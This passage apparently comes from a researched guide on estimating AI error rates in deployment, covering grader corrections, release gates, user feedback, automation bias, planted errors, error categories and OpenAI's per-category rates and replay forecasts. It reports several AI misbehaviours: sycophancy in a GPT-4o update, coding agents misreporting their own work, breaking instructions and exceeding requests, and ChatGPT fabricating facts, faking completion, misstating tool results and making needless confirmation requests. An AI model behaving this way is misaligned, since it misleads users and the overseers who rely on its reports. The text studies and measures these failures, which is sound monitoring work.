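An operator who has human labels could also ignore the grader and estimate the error rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They tested seven graders, and none produced a corrected rate with lower variance than the rate from the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected rate to have lower variance.

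Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two kinds of label. It starts from the human error rate in a random sample and uses the grader to judge whether that sample was unusual. A refined version, PPI++, uses this formula:

estimated rate = human error rate in the sample + *λ* × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 12 errors in a random sample of 1,000 outputs, a rate of 1.2%. The grader flags 18 outputs in the sample, or 1.8%, compared with 1.59% of all traffic. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher error rate than all traffic, so the estimate for all traffic should be a little below 1.2%.

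The weight *λ* sets how far the estimate comes down from 1.2%. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, which gives 1.2% + (1.59% − 1.8%), or 0.99%. PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. When the grader has judged far more outputs than people have, the best weight is close to the error rate among flagged outputs minus the rate among unflagged ones. For the example grader, that is 0.377 − 0.004, or about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 1.12%. PPI++ has the smaller error over many samples, although plain PPI happens to come closer to the truth in this one.

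*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses the paper's formulas with a true error rate of 1%, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and about 100,000 graded outputs. The margins are approximate because the human-labeled sample would contain only about ten errors.

| Method | Margin with the example grader (recall 60%, specificity 99%) | Margin with a better grader (recall 90%, specificity 99.9%) |
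|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 points | ±0.62 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.17 points | ±0.31 points |
| PPI | ±0.73 points | ±0.28 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.55 points | ±0.28 points |

Compared with using human labels alone, the Rogan–Gladen correction almost doubles the margin with the example grader, and PPI++ narrows it only slightly. With the better grader, all three methods cut the margin by half or more. For rare errors, an operator may therefore gain more from reducing the grader's false alarms than from choosing a better formula.

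### When the corrections fail

PPI++ depends on a calibration set that resembles the traffic. Suppose an operator builds one from 500 errors and 500 good outputs to get a precise estimate of recall. The example grader would flag 305 of the 1,000 outputs, or 30.5%. Plain PPI would then estimate the live error rate as 50% + (1.59% − 30.5%), or about 21%, and PPI++ would be even further off. The operator can avoid this by weighting each item according to its chance of selection, if that chance is known.

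The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 1% in this case, because recall and specificity don't depend on how many errors the calibration set contains. That made it suitable for the peer-review study, where 43% of the calibration pairs matched but only a small share of the real ones did. The correction requires the grader to have the same recall and specificity on both sets of data.

That assumption can fail when the monitored system changes. Suppose a new version still makes errors in 1% of outputs, but the errors are subtler and the grader catches only 30% of them. The flagged rate would drop to 1.29%. A correction that still used the old recall of 60% would estimate an error rate of 0.49%, and the operator would wrongly report that errors had halved.

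*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case of this with real models. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one calibration set for both models, increased that deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate calibration sets removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

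One cause was a small denominator, recall + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags errors and good outputs equally often, and dividing by a value near zero magnifies any error in the numerator. *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and about −0.01 for Mohammadi's smallest grader, which flagged nearly everything. PPI++ works better with such graders because the weight it gives their labels shrinks towards zero as *J* does, leaving the error rate estimated from human labels. Fiedler recommends checking *J* separately for each model, with an interval, before reusing a calibration set.

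Having too few labels can be just as damaging. If the calibration set contains 100 good outputs, there is a 37% chance that the example grader flags none of them. Its specificity would then appear to be 100%, and the corrected error rate would be 2.65%. If it flagged two, the corrected rate would be negative.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce such swings. It estimates the error rate together with the grader's recall and false-alarm rate, and keeps the grader's two rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate more stable. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence and does this separately for each group had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best competing method, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

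### A release gate with no link to its grader

Correcting the flagged rate can't help if a monitor never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (June 2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei described such a monitor in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested the agent in simulated English and Mandarin conversations with customers of a Singapore coffee brand. Most conversations had five to nine customer messages.

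The agent had two automatic checks. A grader gave each conversation a pass or fail on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its service. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. Zhang and colleagues compared the gate's results with a full human review of the transcripts and tool calls.

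| Batch | Problems that people confirmed | Caught by the gate | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6–55% |
| Second (100 conversations) | 23 defects | 0 | 0–14% |

These results may not be independent. Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch seems to have been part of the second, in which the gate failed no conversations. The two patterns the gate supposedly caught may instead have come from an automatic log of the grader's low scores.

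The gate missed so much because it did not read those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a suspected-bug note on 125, and the gate passed all of them. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

The grader's categories were also too narrow. Of its 125 notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the grader filed 113 of those under "brand voice". In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader filed this under brand voice too, because it had no category for safety. Across all batches, the grader had no category for half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed.

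Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, giving the grader the cart's contents before and after each step, and connecting its verdicts to the gate. They have not tested these changes. The grader's notes may also include many false alarms. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Between them, they found defects in 20% of the conversations, while the grader had written notes on 57% of the larger set. If the 80 conversations were typical, a gate that failed every conversation with a note would block many good ones.

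The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the defects that people found in the second batch, because with a flagged rate of zero its numerator is specificity − 1, which is never above zero. PPI++ would return the human error rate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if a gate with such low recall did flag some conversations, it would understate the defect rate three- to sixfold. This is a rough illustration, because they measured recall on recurring patterns rather than conversations and had to assume the specificity.

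The study covers one product, and its samples are small. The count of 23 defects in the second batch depends on a single reviewer's judgment. The simulated conversations deliberately included many situations in which the agent had to keep track of earlier messages. The automatic checks were weakest in those situations, so they might catch a larger share of the problems in conversations with real customers.

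## Acceptance, overrides and user feedback

People react to an AI system's outputs as they work. A developer accepts a suggested line of code, a doctor corrects a draft note, and a customer asks the same question again. Operators can record these reactions easily, and for far more outputs than specialists could check. The people reacting also know what they wanted, while a grader can only guess. But their reactions depend on many things besides whether the output was right.

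### What else moves each signal

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a responsible person rejects or changes. Operators collect it along with other signals, each of which can make a system look more or less reliable than it is.

| Signal | Can look too good when | Can look too bad when |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Suggestions are short and easy, or users don't check them | A correct suggestion interrupts the user |
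| Edits | Editing takes effort and users are in a hurry | Users adjust the style to their taste |
| Overrides | Reviewers trust the system too much | Reviewers distrust the system |
| Repeated requests | Users give up instead of asking again | Users want another version of a good answer |
| Ratings | The output flatters the user | A correct answer is unwelcome |
| Complaints | Users don't notice the error, or just leave | Users object to a rule or a price |
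| Reported incidents | Nobody connects the harm with the system | News coverage prompts more reports |

GitHub Copilot suggests code as developers type. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. It tells customers that a rising acceptance rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness", but trust can grow without the suggestions becoming more useful.

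Ratings are easier to interpret but scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who exchanged about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. A language model used to classify the mood of their messages labeled about 8% of turns as positive or negative, most of them negative. Its labels matched people's in 75% of a checked sample. Nam and colleagues caution that mood reflects the user's perception. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

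The apparent failure rate can vary greatly with the signal used. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased requests, 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or about 159 repeats for every dislike. Neither repeats nor dislikes are a count of errors, because most dissatisfied users never click the button and some users repeat requests for reasons other than an error.

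Users can praise a model for a response that should count as a failure. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in two public collections of chats. They also read examples and found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

### Automation bias and low override rates

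Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. This bias makes a low override rate hard to interpret, because people override few outputs both when the outputs are good and when nobody checks them closely.

Suppose reviewers see all 100,000 outputs in the running example and perform exactly as well as the monitor. Later the system gets worse, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its errors.

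| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors overridden | 600 | 600 |
| Good outputs overridden (1%) | 990 | 970 |
| Override rate | 1.59% | 1.57% |
| Errors that get through | 400 | 2,400 |

The override rate barely moves while the number of errors that get through rises sixfold.

The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how incorrect AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers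 had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the absence of correct help rather than the influence of wrong advice.

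The experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates these effects better, because pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample before seeing the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologist then switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these and led the pathologist to abandon a correct judgment in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among assessments where the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

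Experience only partly protects users from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be in a good product, so the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can sway a radiologist, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

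The override rate also depends on the product's design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An operator could therefore lower the override rate just by adding a step to the correction form.

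Warnings can help people judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. If an operator adds similar warnings to a system, overrides may jump because people are checking its advice better, even if the system hasn't changed.

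People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of a bad system until someone checks a sample of the overrides.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An operator can measure how closely reviewers check outputs by planting known errors among them and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security staff this way by inserting stored images of weapons and other threats into X-ray scans of luggage. In an AI product, the operator also has to remove each planted error before it can reach a customer.

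The share of planted errors that reviewers catch estimates their recall, and the share of known good outputs that they accept estimates their specificity. With both, the operator can use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate the true error rate from the override rate. In the example above, an override rate of 1.57%, a recall of 20% and a specificity of 99% give the correct error rate of 3%. An operator who still assumed a recall of 60% would get 0.97% and conclude that nothing had changed. Estimating recall takes a fair number of planted errors, since catching 30 out of 50 leaves a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%.

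Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important text. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

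Reviewers with a low catch rate may be checking too little rather than lacking skill. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this with an AI reviewer, which checked short financial drafts that could contain one wrong figure. When the reviewer could look up only one line in the companies' accounts, it caught a third of the errors. With nine lookups, it caught all of them. Human reviewers may behave differently, but if they miss most planted errors, an operator could try giving them more time before replacing them.

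Planting errors can also change how carefully reviewers check outputs. Airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, so reviewers may be more alert when one output in ten contains a planted error than when one in a hundred contains a real one. Their catch rate in the test would then overstate their catch rate in normal work.

### Experts who disagreed but changed little

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) used planted errors to test whether experts could tell when an AI grader of teaching videos was wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

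The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. After excluding eight unsuitable cases, they had 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that were roughly correct.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, spotting 55% of those that were four points off compared with 29% of those that were two points off.

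If reviewers did equally well on the 100,000 outputs in the running example, they would object to 440 of the harmful errors and 9,900 good outputs. Only about 4% of their objections would be correct. Real errors might be harder to catch than the planted ones, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video itself.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, even when they recognized that the AI's score was wrong. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who spots a bad AI score has good reason to keep their own, so these figures don't show that the planted errors fooled them. But a log of revisions would have barely helped an operator tell the bad AI scores from the good ones, while the separate question about agreement distinguished them fairly well. This gap between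 noticing an error and acting on it would be more dangerous in a product that uses the AI's answer by default, because a reviewer who noticed an error and did nothing would let it through.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also use feedback to train models and to decide which version to release. In April 2025, this practice contributed to OpenAI's release of a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o, meaning one that tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

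The update combined several changes, one of which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, most of the evidence looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, so they were a poor independent check on it.

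Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company relied on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. User feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

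OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some versions early.

Claude's users have shown a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches more than 500,000 user-rated Claude interactions for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or making a personal decision for them. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, often because they had already expressed regret. Many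 people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

### Searching for failures through user reactions

Users' reactions can contain information that no grader has. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict from a conversation whether the user had liked the last reply. The most accurate model recognized 89% of the replies that users liked, but only 62% of those they disliked.

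Feedback can also help a model fix an answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models revised answers that real users had criticized. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases when given the criticism, compared with 70% without it. Criticism raised the smaller model's rate from 26% to 53%. These figures are rough, because another model judged whether each issue was resolved, and its agreement with human labels had a kappa of only 0.24. Criticism also helped in an experiment with planted errors, where the kappa was 0.81.

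Not all criticism points to an error. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter the criticism, and it classified only 48% as criticism that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

OpenAI uses reactions to decide where to look for failures, without treating them as verdicts. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes the search:

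1. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, and look for those in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. They consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change.
3. For each problem, they explain what happened, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user.
4. They group similar problems to reveal patterns, which people can then turn into error categories.

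Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without checking what the user meant, wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only after the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

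The search doesn't need a list of failures to look for, and it reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But it depends on a capable grader. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 found real problems more reliably than the older models o3 and o1.

A twofold difference in violation rates is useful for finding examples, but most violations still occur in conversations where the user's mood doesn't worsen. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a violation and the user's mood worsens in 5% of them. About 1.9% of the conversations with worsening mood would contain a violation, compared with 0.95% of the rest. Even with perfect grading, reading every conversation in which the mood worsened would find only about 10% of the violations. This search is especially likely to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery or agreement with a false belief.

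## Error categories and how often each occurs

An error rate of 1% could mean that one answer in a hundred has a clumsy heading or recommends a dangerous dose. Operators therefore sort errors into categories with fixed definitions and count each category separately. An error that fits no category will go uncounted or be counted in the wrong one. For example, the coffee-ordering agent's grader filed a customer's dairy allergy under "brand voice".

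### From notes to definitions

Reviewers who work from a list of error categories tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. *AI Evals* recommends starting with the traces instead. Someone who knows the product reads them and writes a free-form note about anything that went wrong, even if the model wasn't at fault. For example, a shipping message without a tracking link counts even if the agent has no way to look up the link. In a long trace, the reader can stop at the first failure, since later ones often result from it.

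The reader then groups similar notes and names each group. A language model can suggest groups, but it may combine problems that need different fixes. In the guide's example, a model files both "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues". The work is finished when new traces no longer add or change a category, which researchers call saturation. The guide suggests reading about 100 traces, including at least 30 before a model suggests any groups. A sample of 100 is usually too small to reveal rare failures.

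*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure on a larger scale. The researchers collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents in a code editor or text terminal. GPT-5.4 searched them for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and proposed 29,896. Some were false alarms, in which the developer hadn't complained about the flagged behaviour or the model attributed faults to the agent that the log couldn't show. A second pass by the same model removed nearly half of the proposed episodes, leaving 16,118.

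Two researchers separately wrote notes on 100 random episodes and combined them into a first set of definitions. GPT-5.4 applied the definitions to every episode, and the researchers read ten examples from each category to see whether any needed splitting, merging or rewording. They revised four categories in the second round. In the third, their only change was to merge "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction", because the two overlapped and "inconsistent instruction" covered only 0.11% of episodes.

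| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---:|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a command or tool incorrectly | 2.9% |
| Other | 0.3% |

### Testing the definitions, then freezing them

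Two people should label the same traces independently before anyone relies on the counts. When they disagree, *AI Evals* recommends finding the part of the category definition that caused the disagreement, adding a rule or example to settle it, and relabelling the affected traces.

In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers labeled what went wrong in 100 random episodes and chose exactly the same labels for 79% of them. Tang and colleagues reported this percentage instead of kappa because some labels were rare. However, a raw agreement rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers agree on rare categories. A random 100 episodes would contain only about three in which the agent ran a command incorrectly, so reviewers would need a sample with more such episodes to test that category's definition.

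Once people apply the definitions consistently, the operator freezes them, along with the grader's model and prompt, and starts counting errors. Freezing too early is a mistake because reviewers' idea of a good output changes as they read more examples. If a definition changes later, the operator should recheck old outputs, just as they would after changing the grader's instructions.

### Overlap and the "other" category

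The shares in the table add up to about 131% because an episode can belong to several categories. For example, an agent that ignores a requirement and then claims to have met it has both broken an instruction and misreported its work. About 28% of the misreporting episodes were also in the broken-instruction category. Allowing only one label per failure would make the shares add up to 100%, but the operator would need a rule for choosing the main label, and changing that rule would change the counts even if the system stayed the same. With several labels per failure, the operator has to count separately how many outputs contain at least one error, because adding up the categories would count some outputs more than once.

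Reviewers can use an "other" category for failures that fit no definition. If it grows, the set of categories probably needs a new one. A small "other" category is weaker evidence that the set is complete, since a grader may force unusual failures into the nearest named category. Reading examples from every category, as Tang and colleagues did, can reveal these misplaced failures.

### Separating the symptom from the cause

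If an agent deletes the wrong file, the trace shows the deletion but may not show why it happened. The agent may have misread a clear request, or the request may have been vague. These causes need different fixes, so it helps to record them separately from the symptom. *AI Evals* advises looking into causes only after the team has decided which problems to fix.

Tang and colleagues labelled both symptoms and causes, and allowed "cannot determine" as a cause. GPT-5.4 used that label for 27% of all episodes, and the label made up about half of the causes assigned to faulty code and misreported work. The researchers agreed with each other less often about causes than about symptoms, and gave identical cause labels in 65% of cases. GPT-5.4 matched their final labels in 84% of cases for symptoms and 72% for causes.

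Some cause labels also explain very little. The most common label, which applied to 36% of episodes, was that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. It applied to 74% of the broken-instruction episodes, where it mostly restates the symptom. The cause labels for misdiagnosis are more useful. In 41% of misdiagnosis episodes, the agent had acted before gathering enough information, which a developer could try to fix by making it inspect the project first.

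### Shares and rates

A category's share of all errors can be a misleading guide to how often it occurs. In Tang and colleagues' data, broken instructions made up 49% of episodes in terminal sessions and 32% in editor sessions. But editor sessions had more episodes overall per developer message, 0.132 compared with 0.051. Multiplying share by rate gives roughly 4.3 broken instructions per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 in terminals. Terminal sessions are longer, however, so they had more broken instructions per session, about 34 per 100 sessions compared with 28 in editors.

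An error category's share of all errors can also rise while its rate falls. If an agent's errors drop from 100 to 50 per 1,000 messages, and false reports among them drop from 20 to 15, the share of false reports rises from 20% to 30%. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting and broken instructions grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the total number of episodes per message fell. The growing shares alone therefore don't show that agents misreported their work or broke instructions more often.

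All these figures leave out failures that the developer fixed without mentioning or never noticed. This affects some categories more than others, because a developer is more likely to complain about an ignored instruction than about a small bug that takes a few seconds to correct in the editor.

### OpenAI's rates for 20 categories

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published rates for 20 categories of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of four GPT-5-series models, which reason before they answer. The table shows the rates for ten of the categories in GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models.

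| Category | What counts | Rate per 100,000 assistant turns |
|---|---|---:|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 |
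| False statements about tools | Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | Produces disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the chatbot | 32.1 |
| Claimed background work | Says it is working in the background when it isn't | 8.3 |
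| Mental health | Reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |

"Fabricated facts" covers only cases in which the model's written reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. A wrong date from GPT-5.4 wouldn't count if its reasoning contained no sign of doubt, so the category's rate of 322 per 100,000 is not ChatGPT's rate of factual mistakes. The category would also miss any fabrication that the model didn't mention in its reasoning.

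A separate grader looked for each category, so a reply can fall into several. The share of replies with at least one of these behaviours is between 0.32% (the rate of the most common category, if the categories overlap as much as possible) and 1.44% (the sum of all 20 rates, if they never overlap).

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, Codex traffic, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations and traffic from the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The rates describe ChatGPT in March 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since then.

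GPT-5 Thinking assigned all the labels, and the published rates are not corrected for its errors, so false alarms could distort the rarest categories most. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 27,000 would produce the self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 even if GPT-5.4 never helped with self-harm. At that rate, only about 26 replies in 700,000 would be flagged, so people could read them all and remove the false alarms.

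### Forecasting the rates before release

Williams and colleagues also used the replay method described earlier to predict GPT-5.4's rates. They cut off GPT-5.2 conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The graders labelled these replies, and the share flagged in each category was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations. They also improved the replay system and updated the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

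| Category (rates per 100,000) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

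Replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 launches was off by a factor of 1.5, which is like predicting 15 cases when there were 10.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases, which is the 92% accuracy mentioned earlier. It was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose when replay had predicted a fall. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for this accuracy runs from about 67% to 99%. All 13 involve disallowed content, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on misleading behaviour such as false claims about tools. Nine of the 13 come from earlier launches that the researchers studied in retrospect. When small changes are included, replay got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases.

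The simple forecast that every rate will stay the same is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. This difference is partly inevitable, since the old rate is an excellent forecast when little changes. But an operator doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so they would need a forecast that works in both cases.

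On average, replay scored slightly worse than the simple forecast. The score measured how surprising the real counts would have been if each method's forecast were true, so common behaviours had the most influence. Replay's loss on fabricated facts alone was larger than its overall deficit, but it gained almost as much on false statements about tools. Replay had a small average advantage until the researchers corrected a copying error, which had put the old rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which method is better on average.

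### Why the calculator forecast failed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted that the rate in GPT-5.4 would be about a sixth of the rate in GPT-5.2, but it more than tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for any GPT-5.4 category.

The forecasts were probably off either because people used GPT-5.4 for different things than GPT-5.2 or because the replay system differed from the real product. To separate these explanations, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed the difference in users' requests, so any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates had to come mainly from the replay system. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect that the main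 problem was a difference in how the replay system and the real product generated replies, which they have since fixed.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a later experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. A GPT-5.4-based detector then had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the detector chose the simulated session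 only 11.6% of the time.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on the older WildChat collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Even an error factor of 1.75 would hide many real changes between models, especially since rates vary from week to week within one release.

### Coding agents that oversell their work or avoid checks

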